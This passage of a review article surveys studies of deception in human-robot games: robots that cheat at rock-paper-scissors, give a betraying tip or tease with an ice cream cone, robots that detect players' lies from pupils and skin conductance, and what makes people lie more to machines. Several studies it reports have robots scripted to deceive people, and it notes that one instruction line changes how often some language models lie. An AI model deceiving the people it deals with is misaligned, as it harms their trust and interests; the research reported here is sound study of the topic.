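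The false calls did not significantly affect the players' motivation or how much the game appealed to them. When the researchers revealed what the robot had done, some players liked the idea and others lost interest because they thought it unfair, but overall they were about as willing to play again. They also accepted lying by this robot more readily than lying by robots in general. The older adults in Shim and Arkin's pill-sorting study were likewise slightly more accepting when asked about a particular situation. People may judge a concrete and fairly harmless lie more leniently than the general idea of a lying machine.

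Kneer's experiment with the hotel receptionist gave little sign that people blame a malfunction because they don't believe a machine can lie. People called the robot's false statement a lie as often as the human's. His figures also imply that about 85% of them thought the robot intended to deceive the guest, compared with 83% for the human, and there was no significant difference in how much they blamed the two.

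Unlike Kneer's readers, Nico's opponents didn't know what the robot had seen, so their doubts about the false announcement may have been about its eyesight rather than whether a robot could lie. People also blame robots they meet in person, not only those in written stories. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* describes an experiment in which Robovie, a humanoid that people secretly controlled, made a false statement to participants face to face.

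### Two robots and one bad tip

Players were much quicker to see a plot in the gambling game described in *Scammed By Robots* (Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, 2025). The game used two robots that looked like desk lamps and could not speak. The participant bet chocolate coins on finding the ace among three face-down cards on a tablet. One robot, the "Dealer", seemed to shuffle the cards and played against the participant. The other, the "Advisor", recommended a card by pressing one of three buttons. A hidden researcher started the robots' movements.

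The 48 participants, with an average age of 23, each played ten rounds. The Advisor gave half of them ten correct tips. It gave the other half nine correct tips and then a wrong one in a double-or-nothing round, and they lost everything they had won. The two robots then turned towards each other and made the same cheerful movement.

Heimann Saadon and colleagues did not ask whether the robots had cheated, so that participants could attribute the robots' behavior to error. In the interviews, 18 of the 24 people who got the bad tip brought up the robots' intentions. Of these, 16 described deliberate deceit and two described a mistake. One said the Advisor had "back-stabbed" her and that this had been the plan all along.

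The questionnaire results were consistent with this, though some were weak. People who got the bad tip rated the Advisor as less warm and less competent, and placed the two robots closer together when asked to draw the relationships in the game. The paper reports p-values of 0.05 for warmth and closeness, but ordinary two-sided tests on the statistics it reports give about 0.08 and 0.06. The effect on attitudes to robots in general was clearer. The group that got the bad tip scored higher on all three parts of a standard questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots. In the interviews, 15 of the 20 people in that group who talked about robots in general were negative, compared with one of 22 in the other group.

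Hardly anybody excused the robot's one bad tip, even though it followed nine good ones. The celebration is probably a large part of the reason, because a robot that had made an honest mistake would have no reason to cheer with the opponent afterwards. Nico similarly had no innocent reason to change its hand. The bad tip also came when the most was at stake, which must have made it harder to excuse.

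The experiment can't separate the effects of the bad tip, the loss and the celebration, because they always came together. Some participants may have turned against robots only because they had lost their winnings. Having the Advisor droop after the same bad tip, as it did whenever a participant lost by ignoring its advice, would show how much people forgive an error. Heimann Saadon and colleagues note that the effect on general attitudes may have been temporary, since they measured it while people were still upset.

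### Why engagement can rise while trust falls

Nico's opponents found both cheating versions more engaging than the fair one, even though those who saw the gesture change judged the robot's character more harshly. This may be partly because 20 fair rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a machine were dull, while cheating gave participants something to react to. Hart recalls that participants in the fair group were bored.

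Interest in a robot is different from trust in it, because a player can enjoy a surprise and still consider the robot's next announcement less reliable. A successful trick shows both skill and dishonesty, so it can also raise a player's trust in the robot's ability while lowering trust in its honesty.

Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, separated these judgements. They showed people short videos of the board game Battleship, in which one player was either a man or a Nao robot. In one video this player followed the rules, and in the other he or it moved a ship out of the line of fire and called a hit a miss. After exclusions, 179 people remained, each of whom watched an honest and a dishonest video of the same player. They gave these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

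| Rating | Honest human | Cheating human | Honest robot | Cheating robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |

Cheating greatly reduced trust in both players. It made the human seem slightly less intelligent and the robot slightly more intelligent. Ullman and colleagues suggest that people compare each player with what they expect of its kind, so moving a ship seems crude for an adult but surprising for a robot. People also trusted the cheating robot slightly more than the cheating human, perhaps because they saw less intention in what it did. However, these viewers had nothing at stake, and someone who has just lost a game to a cheating robot may be less impressed.

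In the gambling game, the Advisor's apparent deceit lowered its rating for competence. Heimann Saadon and colleagues think the sense of betrayal may have outweighed any admiration. A simpler possible explanation is that the Advisor's job was to find the ace and it pointed to the wrong card, so anyone who judged it as an adviser had reason to rate it lower.

Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, tried to make deception enjoyable without causing harm. Turkish ice cream sellers tease customers by offering a cone on a long rod and pulling it away as the customer reaches for it, before finally handing it over. The researchers fitted a robot arm with a 55-centimetre rod and a plastic-looking stand-in for the cone, tracked the person's hand, and programmed five such tricks. In one, the robot moved the cone sideways in a hop, and in another it pulled the cone away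 at the last moment and swung it round in a large arc.

They recruited 91 people and had usable data from 90. Everybody received the cone once with the tricks and once without, in random order, and nobody knew beforehand that the robot might tease them. The table shows which handover scored higher on each rating. The effect size is partial eta squared, on which 0.14 already counts as large:

| Rating | Higher with | Effect size |
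|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Tricks | 0.45 |
| Engagement | Tricks | 0.42 |
| Robot's competence | Tricks | 0.06 |
| Robot's reliability | No tricks | 0.50 |
| Robot's transparency | No tricks | 0.36 |
| Robot's benevolence | No tricks | 0.27 |
| Robot's ethics | No tricks | 0.15 |
| Feeling of safety | No tricks | 0.50 |

Kim and colleagues explain the enjoyment with benign violation theory, according to which people laugh when something breaks their expectations but seems harmless. The same broken expectations make the robot harder to predict, and so less reliable. The participants' judgement is fair, because a robot that keeps pulling the cone away is unreliable at handing it over.

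The tricks lasted about four times as long in one group as in another, but the ratings hardly depended on this. People who failed to get the cone also felt no less safe than those who succeeded. That leaves the robot's behaviour as the explanation. But the straight handover was also calmer, so people may have felt less safe because a long rod was swinging near their hands rather than because the robot was deceiving them. A robot that waved the rod just as fast before an honest handover would help to separate the two.

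People's reactions probably also depend on who is harmed by the deception. Gray and Breazeal (2015) built a robot that plans its actions to change what a human opponent believes in a competitive game. They report that people were more willing to team up with a robot that had this kind of ability. Skill at misleading opponents is useful in a partner if people can be sure which side the partner is on, as the participants in the gambling game thought they were.

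Across the studies that Esposito and colleagues reviewed, deception often made games more engaging but usually lowered trust. In a memory game, 37 people trusted a robot less after it gave them wrong suggestions, even though it wasn't competing with them and gained nothing by misleading them. In another experiment, 14 adults entrusted fewer tokens to a robot that had denied its mistake and blamed them. They also found it less kind, but no less intelligent.

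Deception did not always reduce trust. A robot that encouraged people to exercise earned more trust when it claimed to have feelings or preferences. Most of those people either didn't regard the claims as deceptive or didn't mind them. A false statement can damage trust only if someone recognizes it as false and objects to it, so a robot may keep a person's trust merely because the person hasn't noticed the deception.

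### Does permission to bluff change the reaction?

If people object mainly to broken rules, they should resent a robot that lies at Bluff much less than one that cheats at rock-paper-scissors. The results so far fit this idea. Greta's opponents enjoyed a game that consists largely of lying, and players of RoboTower had more fun with a robot that feinted. Nico and the Battleship robot broke the rules, and people judged them dishonest.

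Rehm and André come closest to directly comparing deception inside and outside a game. The same masking smiles made Greta seem less credible as a film critic but did not lower its ratings as a dice player. They had expected players not to hold deceit against Greta in a game that involves deceit. But the two experiments also differed in Greta's voice, the size of its face and how busy people were, and each student saw both versions in the film reviews but not in the dice game. The dice players may also have rated Greta no lower because they did not notice the smiles.

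What people expect from a robot's role seems to matter at least as much as what the written rules allow, though. Heimann Saadon and colleagues told participants they could ignore the Advisor, and nothing in the game required its tips to be right. People still felt betrayed because they had come to believe it was on their side. The ice cream robot had no permission to trick people either, but they enjoyed its tricks.

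Permission to deceive may also protect players' enjoyment better than their trust in the robot. A sensible Bluff player doubts the opponent's claims, so a low trust score can reflect an accurate understanding of the game without any ill feeling. Most of the questionnaires can't distinguish distrust of the robot's next claim from distrust of the robot outside the game. To test whether permission keeps distrust from spreading beyond the game, researchers could have the same robot make the same false calls to two groups, tell only one group that the rules allow it, and then ask everyone to rely on the robot's advice in an unrelated task.

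The evidence so far is limited. Esposito and colleagues rate its certainty as low to moderate and did not pool the results because the studies measured such different things. Of the 2,663 people in their 16 studies, 1,565 were in one study, and several of the others had fewer than 25 participants. The players in the games with Greta, Nico and the lamp-like robots were students or mostly young adults, and each took part in a single session. A script or a hidden operator decided when the robot would deceive, so the robot could not respond to a player who became suspicious.

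Short sessions especially limit the findings on engagement, because cheating that surprises players the first time may only annoy them by the tenth. Nobody in the rock-paper-scissors or ice cream experiments played long enough to show whether the fun wears off, as the effect of Dragan and colleagues' feints did, or whether the lost trust comes back.

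## Can a robot tell when a human player is lying?

Greta's opponents tried to detect its lies from its face and voice. A robot can look for similar signs in a person, and with suitable sensors it can also detect changes a human would miss, such as a slight increase in sweat. Robot designers have worked on this since at least 2010, when *A Card Playing Humanoid for Understanding Socio-emotional Interaction* described the groundwork for a robot that would play poker and watch people for nonverbal signs of deception.

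### How lying might show in the body

Arousal and mental effort are the easiest factors in the four-factor theory to measure with sensors. A player who worries about being caught in a lie may become tense. The nervous system then responds as it does to other stress, for example by making the hands sweat and narrowing the blood vessels near the skin. Making up a lie can also take more thought than telling the truth, and people's pupils widen when they think hard.

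| Measure | Sensor | Expected change during a lie | Other common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Electrodes that pass a tiny current across the skin | Rises, because sweat conducts electricity | Excitement, movement |
| Skin temperature | Wristband or thermal camera | Usually falls, because less blood reaches the skin | Room temperature |
| Heart rate | Wristband, armband or chest strap | Unclear: studies have found both rises and falls | Excitement, movement |
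| Pupil width | Eye-tracking glasses | Widens with mental effort | Changes in light |
| Blinking | Eye-tracking glasses | Unclear: studies have found both more and less | Tiredness, conversation |

None of these changes is unique to lying, so researchers collect readings while people make true and false statements and train a program to tell the two apart. The examples may come from the player the robot is facing or from other people.

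### The iCub's magic trick

Pasquali, Gonzalez-Billandon and colleagues (2020), in *Magic iCub*, programmed a childlike humanoid robot to find the one card that a player had lied about. The robot ran the game itself, without a hidden operator choosing its answers. The trick went as follows:

1. The player drew six cards from a deck of 84 fanciful drawings, picked one of them as the secret card and memorized it.
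2. The player looked at all six, shuffled them and laid them face down.
3. iCub pointed to the cards one at a time, and the player picked each one up and described it. The robot had told the player to describe the secret card in a "deceitful and creative way" and the others truthfully.
4. Eye-tracking glasses measured the player's right pupil. For each description, the program compared the pupil's average width with its width during five seconds of rest before the first card.
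5. iCub named the card with the widest average pupil as the secret one.

The robot was right for 30 of 34 players, or 88.2%, while guessing would have been right one time in six. The researchers had excluded five other players for reasons such as misunderstanding the rules or a change in the room's light. Their questionnaire analysis covers all 39 players and counts eight failures, a success rate of 79%, which is still far better than guessing.

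The players' pupils were wider for the secret card only while they described it, not while iCub pointed to it. This fits the idea that the robot detected the effort of making something up. But the lie had to be creative, while a true description only had to report what was on the card. The robot failed with one player who lied by being vague and with another who said they were used to creative thinking. A third player's pupils were narrowest during the lie, the opposite of everyone else's pattern. Asking players to describe one of the true cards in rhyme would help show whether the robot was detecting dishonesty or only invention. A lie in Bluff takes just a few words, so it may widen the pupils much less.

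The robot also had the advantage of knowing that exactly one of the six descriptions was a lie, so it only had to rank them. In a second round, the same players could lie about as many cards as they liked, and iCub judged each description separately. Pasquali, Gaggero and colleagues report in *Human vs Robot Lie Detector* that it was right 70.8% of the time and caught 57% of the lies. Their figures imply that about 46% of the descriptions were lies, so a robot that judged every description true would have been right about 54% of the time. They also imply that iCub wrongly flagged about 17% of the true descriptions as lies.

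Pasquali, Gaggero and colleagues then asked people to judge 20 video clips from this second round, ten true and ten false. The 117 people who finished the survey were right 53.9% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. They said they relied most on how complex the description was, and on filler words, signs of uncertainty and fake smiles.

Their score should not be compared directly with iCub's 70.8%, because the researchers chose ten clips that iCub had judged correctly and ten that it had got wrong, so its original score on this set was 50%. They later trained a new program on the other descriptions, and it judged 14 of the 20 clips correctly. That is better than the average person, but with so few clips the difference could be due to chance.

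People did better on the clips that had fooled iCub (58.4%) than on the ones it had judged correctly (49.6%). They may have noticed things that pupil width does not show, so Pasquali and colleagues suggest that people and robots could work together. One person judged 19 of the 20 clips correctly. If all 117 people had been guessing, the chance of anyone doing that well would have been about 1 in 400. He took pauses for thought as a sign of honesty, though many people would take them as a sign of lying. His one mistake was to distrust an honest player who had moved a leg.

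### Do people lie to a robot as they lie to a person?

Most research on the signs of lying comes from conversations between people, and those signs might change when the listener is a machine. To find out, Gonzalez-Billandon, Aroyo and colleagues (2019), in *Can a Robot Catch You Lying?*, staged police interviews rather than a game. Participants watched a video of a robbery and then answered ten questions from the robot iCub and ten from a human investigator. They had to tell the truth in one session and, in the other, which used a different video, lie to protect a relative who had committed the crime. The researchers told them their payment would depend on how well they kept to the role. The analysis covers 26 people.

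Liars took longer to start answering, had wider pupils and said less in reply to open questions. These differences were similar whether the interviewer was a human or a robot. Whether or not they were lying, people had wider pupils when they faced the human and fixed their gaze more often on the robot. People therefore seem to show similar signs of lying to a robot as to a human, although a study of 26 people could miss a modest difference.

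The researchers trained a program on 80% of the participants and tested it on the rest. It caught 82 of 100 lies but also flagged 44 of 100 true answers, for an accuracy of 69%. On interviews from an earlier experiment, its accuracy fell to 63%. When the researchers trained and tested it on different answers from the same people, accuracy rose to 73%, mainly because it flagged fewer true answers. A robot would probably do best with someone whose earlier answers it had been trained on. The program also depended on people to mark by hand when each answer began and ended, so it was not ready to run during a conversation.

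Iacob and Tapus studied the same question with a card game that tempted people to lie to a robot or a human partner. Heart rate and skin conductance, recorded by an armband, correlated with lying, as did the position and orientation of the face (*Detecting deception in HRI using minimally-invasive and noninvasive techniques*, 2019). They had earlier tried thermal and depth cameras while a robot interrogated people after a mock crime (*First Attempts in Deception Detection in HRI*).

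In a companion paper, *The Impact of a Robot Game Partner When Studying Deception* (2019), Iacob and Tapus found that players' skin conductance, eye openness and head position differed between robot and human partners. This need not conflict with the interview study, where people's eyes also behaved differently with the robot in general. A detector trained on human pairs could wrongly treat these general differences as signs of lying, so it should compare each player with their own behaviour towards the same partner.

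Iacob and Tapus wanted sensors that would not disturb the interaction because they had in mind robots that care for patients. Iacob notes in *Lie detection in human-robot interactions using noninvasive and minimally-invasive devices and sensors* that patients sometimes deceive such robots to avoid following medical advice. A patient might accept a wristband or a camera but is unlikely to put on electrodes for every conversation.

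### Bluff with a Nao robot

In the iCub trick and the staged interviews, the experimenter decided when people would lie. Ahmad and colleagues wanted people to choose for themselves, so they used two-player Bluff. In their first experiment, 43 people played against a Nao robot. In the second, 41 people played against another opponent while the Nao sat next to them and advised whether to accept or reject that opponent's claims. Everyone played four games.

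In the first experiment, the hidden operator had the robot announce its claims, such as "I selected two Kings", and say "I think you are bluffing" when it made a challenge. In the second experiment, the robot never spoke about the participant's claims, so people were lying in its presence but not to it.

Of the six bodily measures, skin conductance and skin temperature differed significantly between lies and true claims in both experiments. Heart rate did so only in the second, and blinking and the volume of blood in each pulse did so in neither. The p-values for conductance in the first experiment (0.04) and heart rate in the second (0.045) were just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and with 12 comparisons, one or two such results could easily arise by chance. The temperature differences were much stronger.

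The averages themselves are strange:

| Measure | Against the Nao: true claims | Against the Nao: lies | Nao as adviser: true claims | Nao as adviser: lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Skin temperature (°C) | 28.1 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 28.0 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 105.1 | 101.4 | 101.5 | 105.9 |
| Blink duration | 310 | 319 | 317 | 302 |

Players' skin conductance, temperature and heart rate were lower when they lied in the first experiment, but higher when they lied in the second. The figures for true claims in one experiment also nearly match those for lies in the other. Ahmad and colleagues do not discuss this reversal. They explain the conductance result by saying that lying is stressful and stress raises conductance, which fits only the second experiment.

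Somebody may have swapped the labels for one experiment, either in the data or only in the published table. This explanation is simpler than the idea that competing against a robot and cooperating with one have opposite effects on a liar's body, which would not explain why two different groups produced almost the same pairs of numbers. The researchers have shared their data, so others can check. Until someone does, the study is poor evidence about whether conductance rises or falls when people lie at Bluff.

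The temperature gap is also suspiciously large. Lies and true claims from the same games differed by more than a degree, although skin temperature changes slowly. Part of the gap may reflect differences between people. The analysis treated the profiles of lying and honest behaviour as if they came from separate groups. The reported statistics imply that it used 71 profiles in the first experiment, but 43 people could have supplied 86, so some people seem to be missing from one side of the comparison.

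### What the 80% accuracy means

Ahmad and colleagues trained seven kinds of program to classify the readings as honest or deceptive. The best was 71% accurate in the first experiment and 75% accurate in the second. They then used incremental transfer learning, which passes what a program has learned from one set of data to another in stages. They split the data from each experiment into parts, trained a program on the first part of the first experiment, used the result to help train a program on the first part of the second, and continued in this way. With this method, the best program classified readings from the second experiment with 80% accuracy.

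That program was a logistic regression, which adds up the measures with a weight for each. Without transfer, the same method had scored 69%. The improvement is hard to reconcile with the published averages, because a program that had learned from the first experiment to associate low conductance with lying would start with the wrong association for the second. If the labels are wrong only in the table, the two experiments agree and the improvement makes sense. Ahmad and colleagues do not explain which data they held back for testing at this stage, so there may be other explanations. The program would also probably score lower on new players, because it was picked as the best of seven after the scores were known. The other six scored between 58% and 77%.

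A larger problem is that the programs classified each person's average profiles, not single claims. To build these profiles, the researchers already had to know which claims were lies. A robot doesn't know this during a game and has to judge one claim at a time. The study therefore does not support Ahmad and colleagues' conclusion that a robot could detect lies in real time. The robot also did not use any of these programs when it decided whether to challenge.

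Ondras and Gunes (2018), in *Detecting Deception and Suspicion in Dyadic Game Interactions*, show how much harder it is to judge single claims. Twenty people played a version of Cheat in pairs, without a robot, wearing a skin conductance sensor on each wrist. Players discarded one card at a time and had to say that it belonged to the current suit. The recordings contain 496 lies and 635 true claims, and the program had to classify them individually:

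| What the program had to detect | Accuracy on new people | Accuracy on people it had trained on |
|---|---|---|
| A lie | 52% | 63% |
| A player's suspicion of the opponent | 57% | 76% |

Guessing would score about 50% because the researchers had balanced the examples, so the program could hardly detect a stranger's lies. The comparison with the study by Ahmad and colleagues is not exact, because they also measured temperature, heart rate and blinking. But averaging probably accounts for much of the difference, since it removes the random variation that hides the effect of a single lie.

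Suspicion was easier to detect than lying. Ondras and Gunes counted a player who called "Cheat!" as suspicious, but the signal they used runs until about three seconds after the call, so it may include excitement at seeing the card turned over. Still, a robot might mistake suspicion for lying. Foucher and Huckauf's dice game showed the same risk.

Higher stakes may make lies easier to detect. Ondras and Gunes cite a study by Sung and colleagues in which people played poker for their own money and a program detected deception with about 71% accuracy. The program combined skin conductance, heart rate and vocal pitch, so the stakes may not be the only reason it did better.

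A more recent study, *Facial Expression and Physiological Analysis of Bluffing in Card Game Psychological Warfare* (Nagasawa and Sumi, 2026), also examined the faces of twelve people as they played a bluffing card game against one another. When players bluffed, their heart rate and skin conductance rose, but they often smiled and seldom showed negative emotions. A robot that judged only by the face might mistake a tense bluffer for a cheerful player. However, the researchers had told players to bluff, and the players marked their own bluffs on video afterwards by looking for moments when they had disguised their expressions, so the many smiles are not surprising.

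### Do liars get used to lying?

Ahmad and colleagues also wanted to know whether the bodily signs of lying fade with practice. They write that repeated lying can lead to habituation, a gradual weakening of the response to the same situation. If so, players' bodily responses when lying and when telling the truth should have been more alike in the fourth game than in the first.

Two experiments tested this for six measures, and 11 of the 12 tests found no effect, with p-values of 0.37 or more. The twelfth, for blood volume pulse in the second experiment, had a p-value of 0.054. The paper reports this as significant, although it is above the usual threshold of 0.05, and at least one of 12 tests would give a p-value this low by chance about half the time.

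Skin temperature fell after the first game in both experiments. But the gap between lies and true claims did not change detectably, so the fall is not evidence that people got used to lying. They may have cooled down while sitting still. Habituation is still possible, because a gradual change could go undetected in groups of this size, and four short games may not be enough practice.

### When should a robot act on an alarm?

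Suppose a future robot really could judge single claims with 80% accuracy, catching 80% of lies and correctly accepting 80% of true claims. Its alarms would still be wrong quite often if most claims were true. Out of 100 claims, say 30 are false:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| True claims | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Only 24 of the 38 alarms are right, or 63%. There are so many true claims that even a small share of mistakes about them produces many false alarms. The proportion of claims that are false is called the base rate, and it changes the value of an alarm a great deal:

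| Base rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 4.5%, as in the large Diplomacy dataset | 16% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 63% |
| 55%, as in Ana's two games | 83% |

In two-player Bluff, a challenge helps the challenger on average when the claim is more likely false than true. If 30% of claims are false, a robot with no other information should never challenge, but with this detector it should challenge whenever the alarm goes off. Each correct challenge puts the robot ahead by the number of cards in the claim, and each mistaken one sets it back by the same number. If every claim is for two cards, 24 correct challenges and 14 mistaken ones over 100 claims leave the robot 20 cards better off than if it had accepted every claim.

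There is a simple rule for when this works. If the detector is right about a share *a* of both lies and true claims, and a share *b* of claims are false, an alarm is more likely right than wrong when

*ab* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which simplifies to *a* + *b* > 1.

A detector with 80% accuracy helps a robot decide when to challenge a claim in Bluff only if more than 20% of claims are false, and a detector with 60% accuracy helps only if more than 40% are false.

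Real detectors make different numbers of mistakes about lies and true statements. The table shows what would happen if those described above kept the same error rates in a game where 30% of statements were false:

| Detector | Lies caught | True statements flagged | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCub's second round | 57% | 17% | 58% |
| Interview program, new people | 82% | 44% | 44% |
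| Interview program, people it had trained on | 71% | 24% | 55% |

The interview program caught the most lies when it judged new people, but a robot that challenged every time the program flagged a lie would lose cards. Gonzalez-Billandon and colleagues had tuned it to miss as few lies as possible, reasoning that an interviewer can check a suspicion afterwards. A Bluff player can check a suspicion only by challenging.

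The robot should also use its own cards to judge a claim. An alarm from the 80% detector multiplies the odds of a lie by four, so with a base rate of 30%, it raises the chance of a lie to about 63%. Suppose the robot holds two queens and the player claims two more. If that makes a lie as likely as the truth before the alarm, the same alarm raises the chance of a lie to 80%.

A good detector would also change how people play. A player who noticed that the robot caught most lies would probably lie less often. A larger share of the robot's alarms would then be false, even if its sensors worked as well as before. Players could also try to fool the sensors, for example by doing mental arithmetic while telling the truth to widen their pupils.

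### What people do with an AI's verdict

A robot might tell a person that an opponent is lying and let the person make the challenge. The person would then have to decide how much to trust the robot. Researchers from Würzburg, Duisburg, Berlin and Toulouse tested this with written statements rather than bodily signs.

Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, had people write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. After removing unsuitable answers, they used the remaining 1,536 statements from 768 people to train a program based on BERT, a language model from Google. The program correctly classified 67% of statements overall, including 81% of the lies and 53% of the true statements.

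Another 2,040 people each read one statement and decided whether to call it a lie. They earned £0.50 for a correct answer, and an accusation put the writer's bonus at risk. Everyone knew that half the statements were false. One group had no detector, and a second always saw the detector's verdict. The other two groups could buy the verdict for £0.05, but the researchers withheld it from one of these groups and refunded them.

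| Group | Share who accused the writer |
|---|---|
| No detector | 19% |
| Everyone saw the verdict | 30% |
| Could ask, but the verdict was withheld | 23% |
| Could ask and would receive it | 32% |
| Those in the last group who asked | 58% |
| Those in the last group who did not ask | 20% |

Without the detector, people accused far fewer writers than had lied, and their judgements were right only 46% of the time. The detector made accusations more common, especially among those who asked for it. When it labelled a statement a lie, 85% of those who had asked for the verdict accused the writer, compared with 40% in the group where everyone saw it.

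Most of the increase in accusations must have come from seeing the verdict, although people who ask for a lie detector may also be more suspicious to begin with. In the group whose verdicts were withheld, those who had asked accused 28% of writers and the others 21%. That difference could be due to chance, and even if it was real, it is much too small to explain an accusation rate of 58%.

Von Schenk and colleagues also argue that people who would not have asked for the verdict ignore it when they see it anyway. Their figures fit this well. If 31% of the people who automatically saw the verdict behaved like those who asked for it, and the rest behaved like those who did not, the expected share accusing the writer would be 40% after a verdict of "lie" and 15% after "truth". The actual figures were 40% and 13%. This evidence is indirect, because nobody took part in both conditions.

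The researchers suggest that a lie-detection program may let people shift responsibility for an accusation onto it. But people who expected to feel guilty about a false accusation were no more likely to ask for its verdict. Those who thought the program spotted lies better than people do were more likely to ask, so many may simply have wanted to be right. In *AI in Lie Detection* (2024), the University of Würzburg's press release about the experiment, von Schenk warns that such programs could significantly disrupt social harmony by making people voice suspicion more often.

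Bluff players have less reason to hold back from challenging, since a mistaken challenge helps the honest opponent and need not be taken as an insult. Players already challenge freely, so a robot's advice might change the number of challenges less than it changed the number of accusations here.

Following the program also made sense in this experiment only because half the statements were lies. If 30% had been lies and the program's error rates had stayed the same, 42% of its "lie" verdicts would have been right. People who followed those verdicts as often as the participants who asked for them would then have accused more honest writers than liars.

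## Which circumstances make people and language models lie more or less?

A lie detector's alarm is more likely to be right where lies are common, so designing a robot to detect lies requires knowing what makes people lie. Wagner's robot decided whether to lie based on the points at stake, its disposition and the chance of being challenged. People also respond to circumstances that his outcome matrices leave out, such as whether a person or a machine is listening. For some language models, adding a single line to the instructions changes how often they lie.

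### A person or a machine at the other end

In *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018), 468 students in Zurich each tossed a coin ten times, usually at home, and reported each result. They earned 2 Swiss francs (about $2) for each win they reported. Nobody watched the tosses, so no student could be caught lying.

Some students reported "heads" or "tails" to an experimenter in a Skype call without video or a Skype chat. Others filled in an online form or called an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices. All the students used the same wording, and the researchers promised not to ask about the results.

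The researchers could not tell who had lied, but they could estimate how much each group lied, because about half of all tosses should win. If students report every win truthfully and turn a share *m* of their losses into wins, the share of tosses they report as wins is

*p* = 0.5 + 0.5*m*, which gives *m* = 2*p* − 1.

The researchers ran the experiment in two waves a year apart, and the call and the form appeared in both:

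| How students reported | Students | Tosses reported as wins | Estimated share of losses reported as wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a person | 152 | 53.5% and 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Chat with a person | 86 | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Call to an automated voice | 69 | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Online form | 161 | 62.0% and 61.3% | 23.4% |

Students lied about three times as often on the form as in a call to a person. Having to speak aloud does not fully explain the difference, because students who called an automated system with a recorded human voice lied about as much as those who used the form, and significantly more than those who called a person. Students who typed to a person in a chat also lied significantly less than those who typed into the form.

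Maréchal and colleagues think people care less about looking honest when nobody is there to hear them. The students' reports support this. By luck alone, 5.5% of students should win eight or more tosses, but 20.9% of those who reported to a machine claimed that many wins, compared with 8.4% of those who reported to a person. Claims of six or seven wins, which look less suspicious, were about equally common in both groups. In a separate survey, 156 people imagined themselves in the experiment and said they would worry less about their image when reporting to the automated voice.

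Students may also have wanted to avoid an awkward moment on the phone, since the experimenter might cough or hesitate on hearing of a ninth win. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but consider it part of the same concern about image.

Two earlier experiments found no significant difference in honesty between telephone and computer reports. Maréchal and colleagues point out that those experiments changed two things at once, the presence of a listener and the use of speech. But their own comparison of the call with the form also changed both, and it found a large gap each time. Changing the two together therefore can't explain the earlier results, and the size of the effect may depend on other details of the task.

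In a second experiment, 380 new students all reported one set of tosses under the same conditions, then chose between the call and the form for another set. About half chose each. For each extra win a student reported in the first set, the chance of choosing the form rose by about four percentage points. Some students with high scores were lucky rather than lying, so the link between actual lying and choosing the form is probably stronger than this.

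People who negotiate through an agent are even further removed from any lie the agent tells. Studies suggest that people endorse more deceptive tactics when an agent negotiates for them than when they negotiate themselves. This is weaker evidence than false reports that earned real money, because endorsing a tactic is easier than using it.

### Partners with a face

In *Can Robots Trust Us?*, Diana, Hortensius and Kret (2025) had people play a coin-toss game with a humanoid avatar on a screen, a machine-like robot, or a person who posed as another participant but worked for the researchers. They gave each partner either large or small pupils, using special contact lenses for the person. An earlier study had found that people are more honest with a human partner whose pupils are large.

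The researchers tested 97 Europeans in a laboratory and 103 members of the public. In their preliminary results, as in those from Zurich, participants were more honest with the person than with the avatar or the robot. Large pupils seemed to widen this gap and small pupils to narrow it. This would make sense if large pupils encourage honesty more on a person's face than on a machine's.

In Japan, 75 people played the same game and seemed about equally dishonest with all three partners, except for a slight difference between the avatar and the person when both had small pupils. Small pupils had evened out the Europeans' behaviour. Diana and colleagues suggest that the effect of such cues varies by culture, but the Japanese group was less than half the size of the European one, so the study could more easily have missed a difference in Japan.

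Bluffing in poker is within the rules, unlike misreporting a coin toss. In *Comparative Study of Human Behavior in Card Playing with a Humanoid Playmate*, Kim and Suzuki compared how people played poker against a human and against a humanoid robot. They studied how the opponent and the strength of a player's cards affected the decision to bluff. The robot handled real cards. Its arm and hand followed movements scripted in advance, according to *Human-Humanoid Social Interaction*, a page by UTAIL, the researchers' laboratory at the University of Tsukuba.

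Kim and Suzuki found that the strength of a player's hand was related to how the player bet and to their nonverbal behaviour. This is expected, because any sensible player bets differently with good and bad cards, whoever the opponent is. But it matters when comparing opponents, because a player with a strong hand has no need to bluff, and somebody who happens to get better cards against the robot will seem more honest with it. Researchers therefore have to compare bluffs on equally weak hands, just as in Bluff they have to separate the lies players are forced to tell from those they choose to tell.

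Results from Diplomacy, which also allows lying, are mixed. People marked more of their messages to Cicero as lies than their messages to humans, but broke slightly fewer commitments to it. If people are more honest with humans than with machines mainly to protect their image, the difference should be small in a game like Bluff, where a false claim doesn't harm anyone's reputation.

### A robot that watches

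When a robot opponent looks at the player after a claim, the look may work as a mild accusation. Schellen, Bossi and Wykowska (2021), in *Robot Gaze Behavior Affects Honesty in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this with a robot on a screen. They told 33 people that a live video link connected them to iCub, and analysed the results of 30.

In each of 100 turns, iCub pointed to a coloured circle as if trying to remember a sequence. The participant saw the correct answer and told the robot whether it had chosen correctly. A true reply earned €0.05. A false one earned €0.15 if it went undetected and lost €0.15 if the participant was caught, which happened at random a third of the time. On average, a lie therefore earned

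(2/3 × €0.15) − (1/3 × €0.15) = €0.05,

exactly as much as the truth. After each reply, the robot either looked straight at the participant or looked away.

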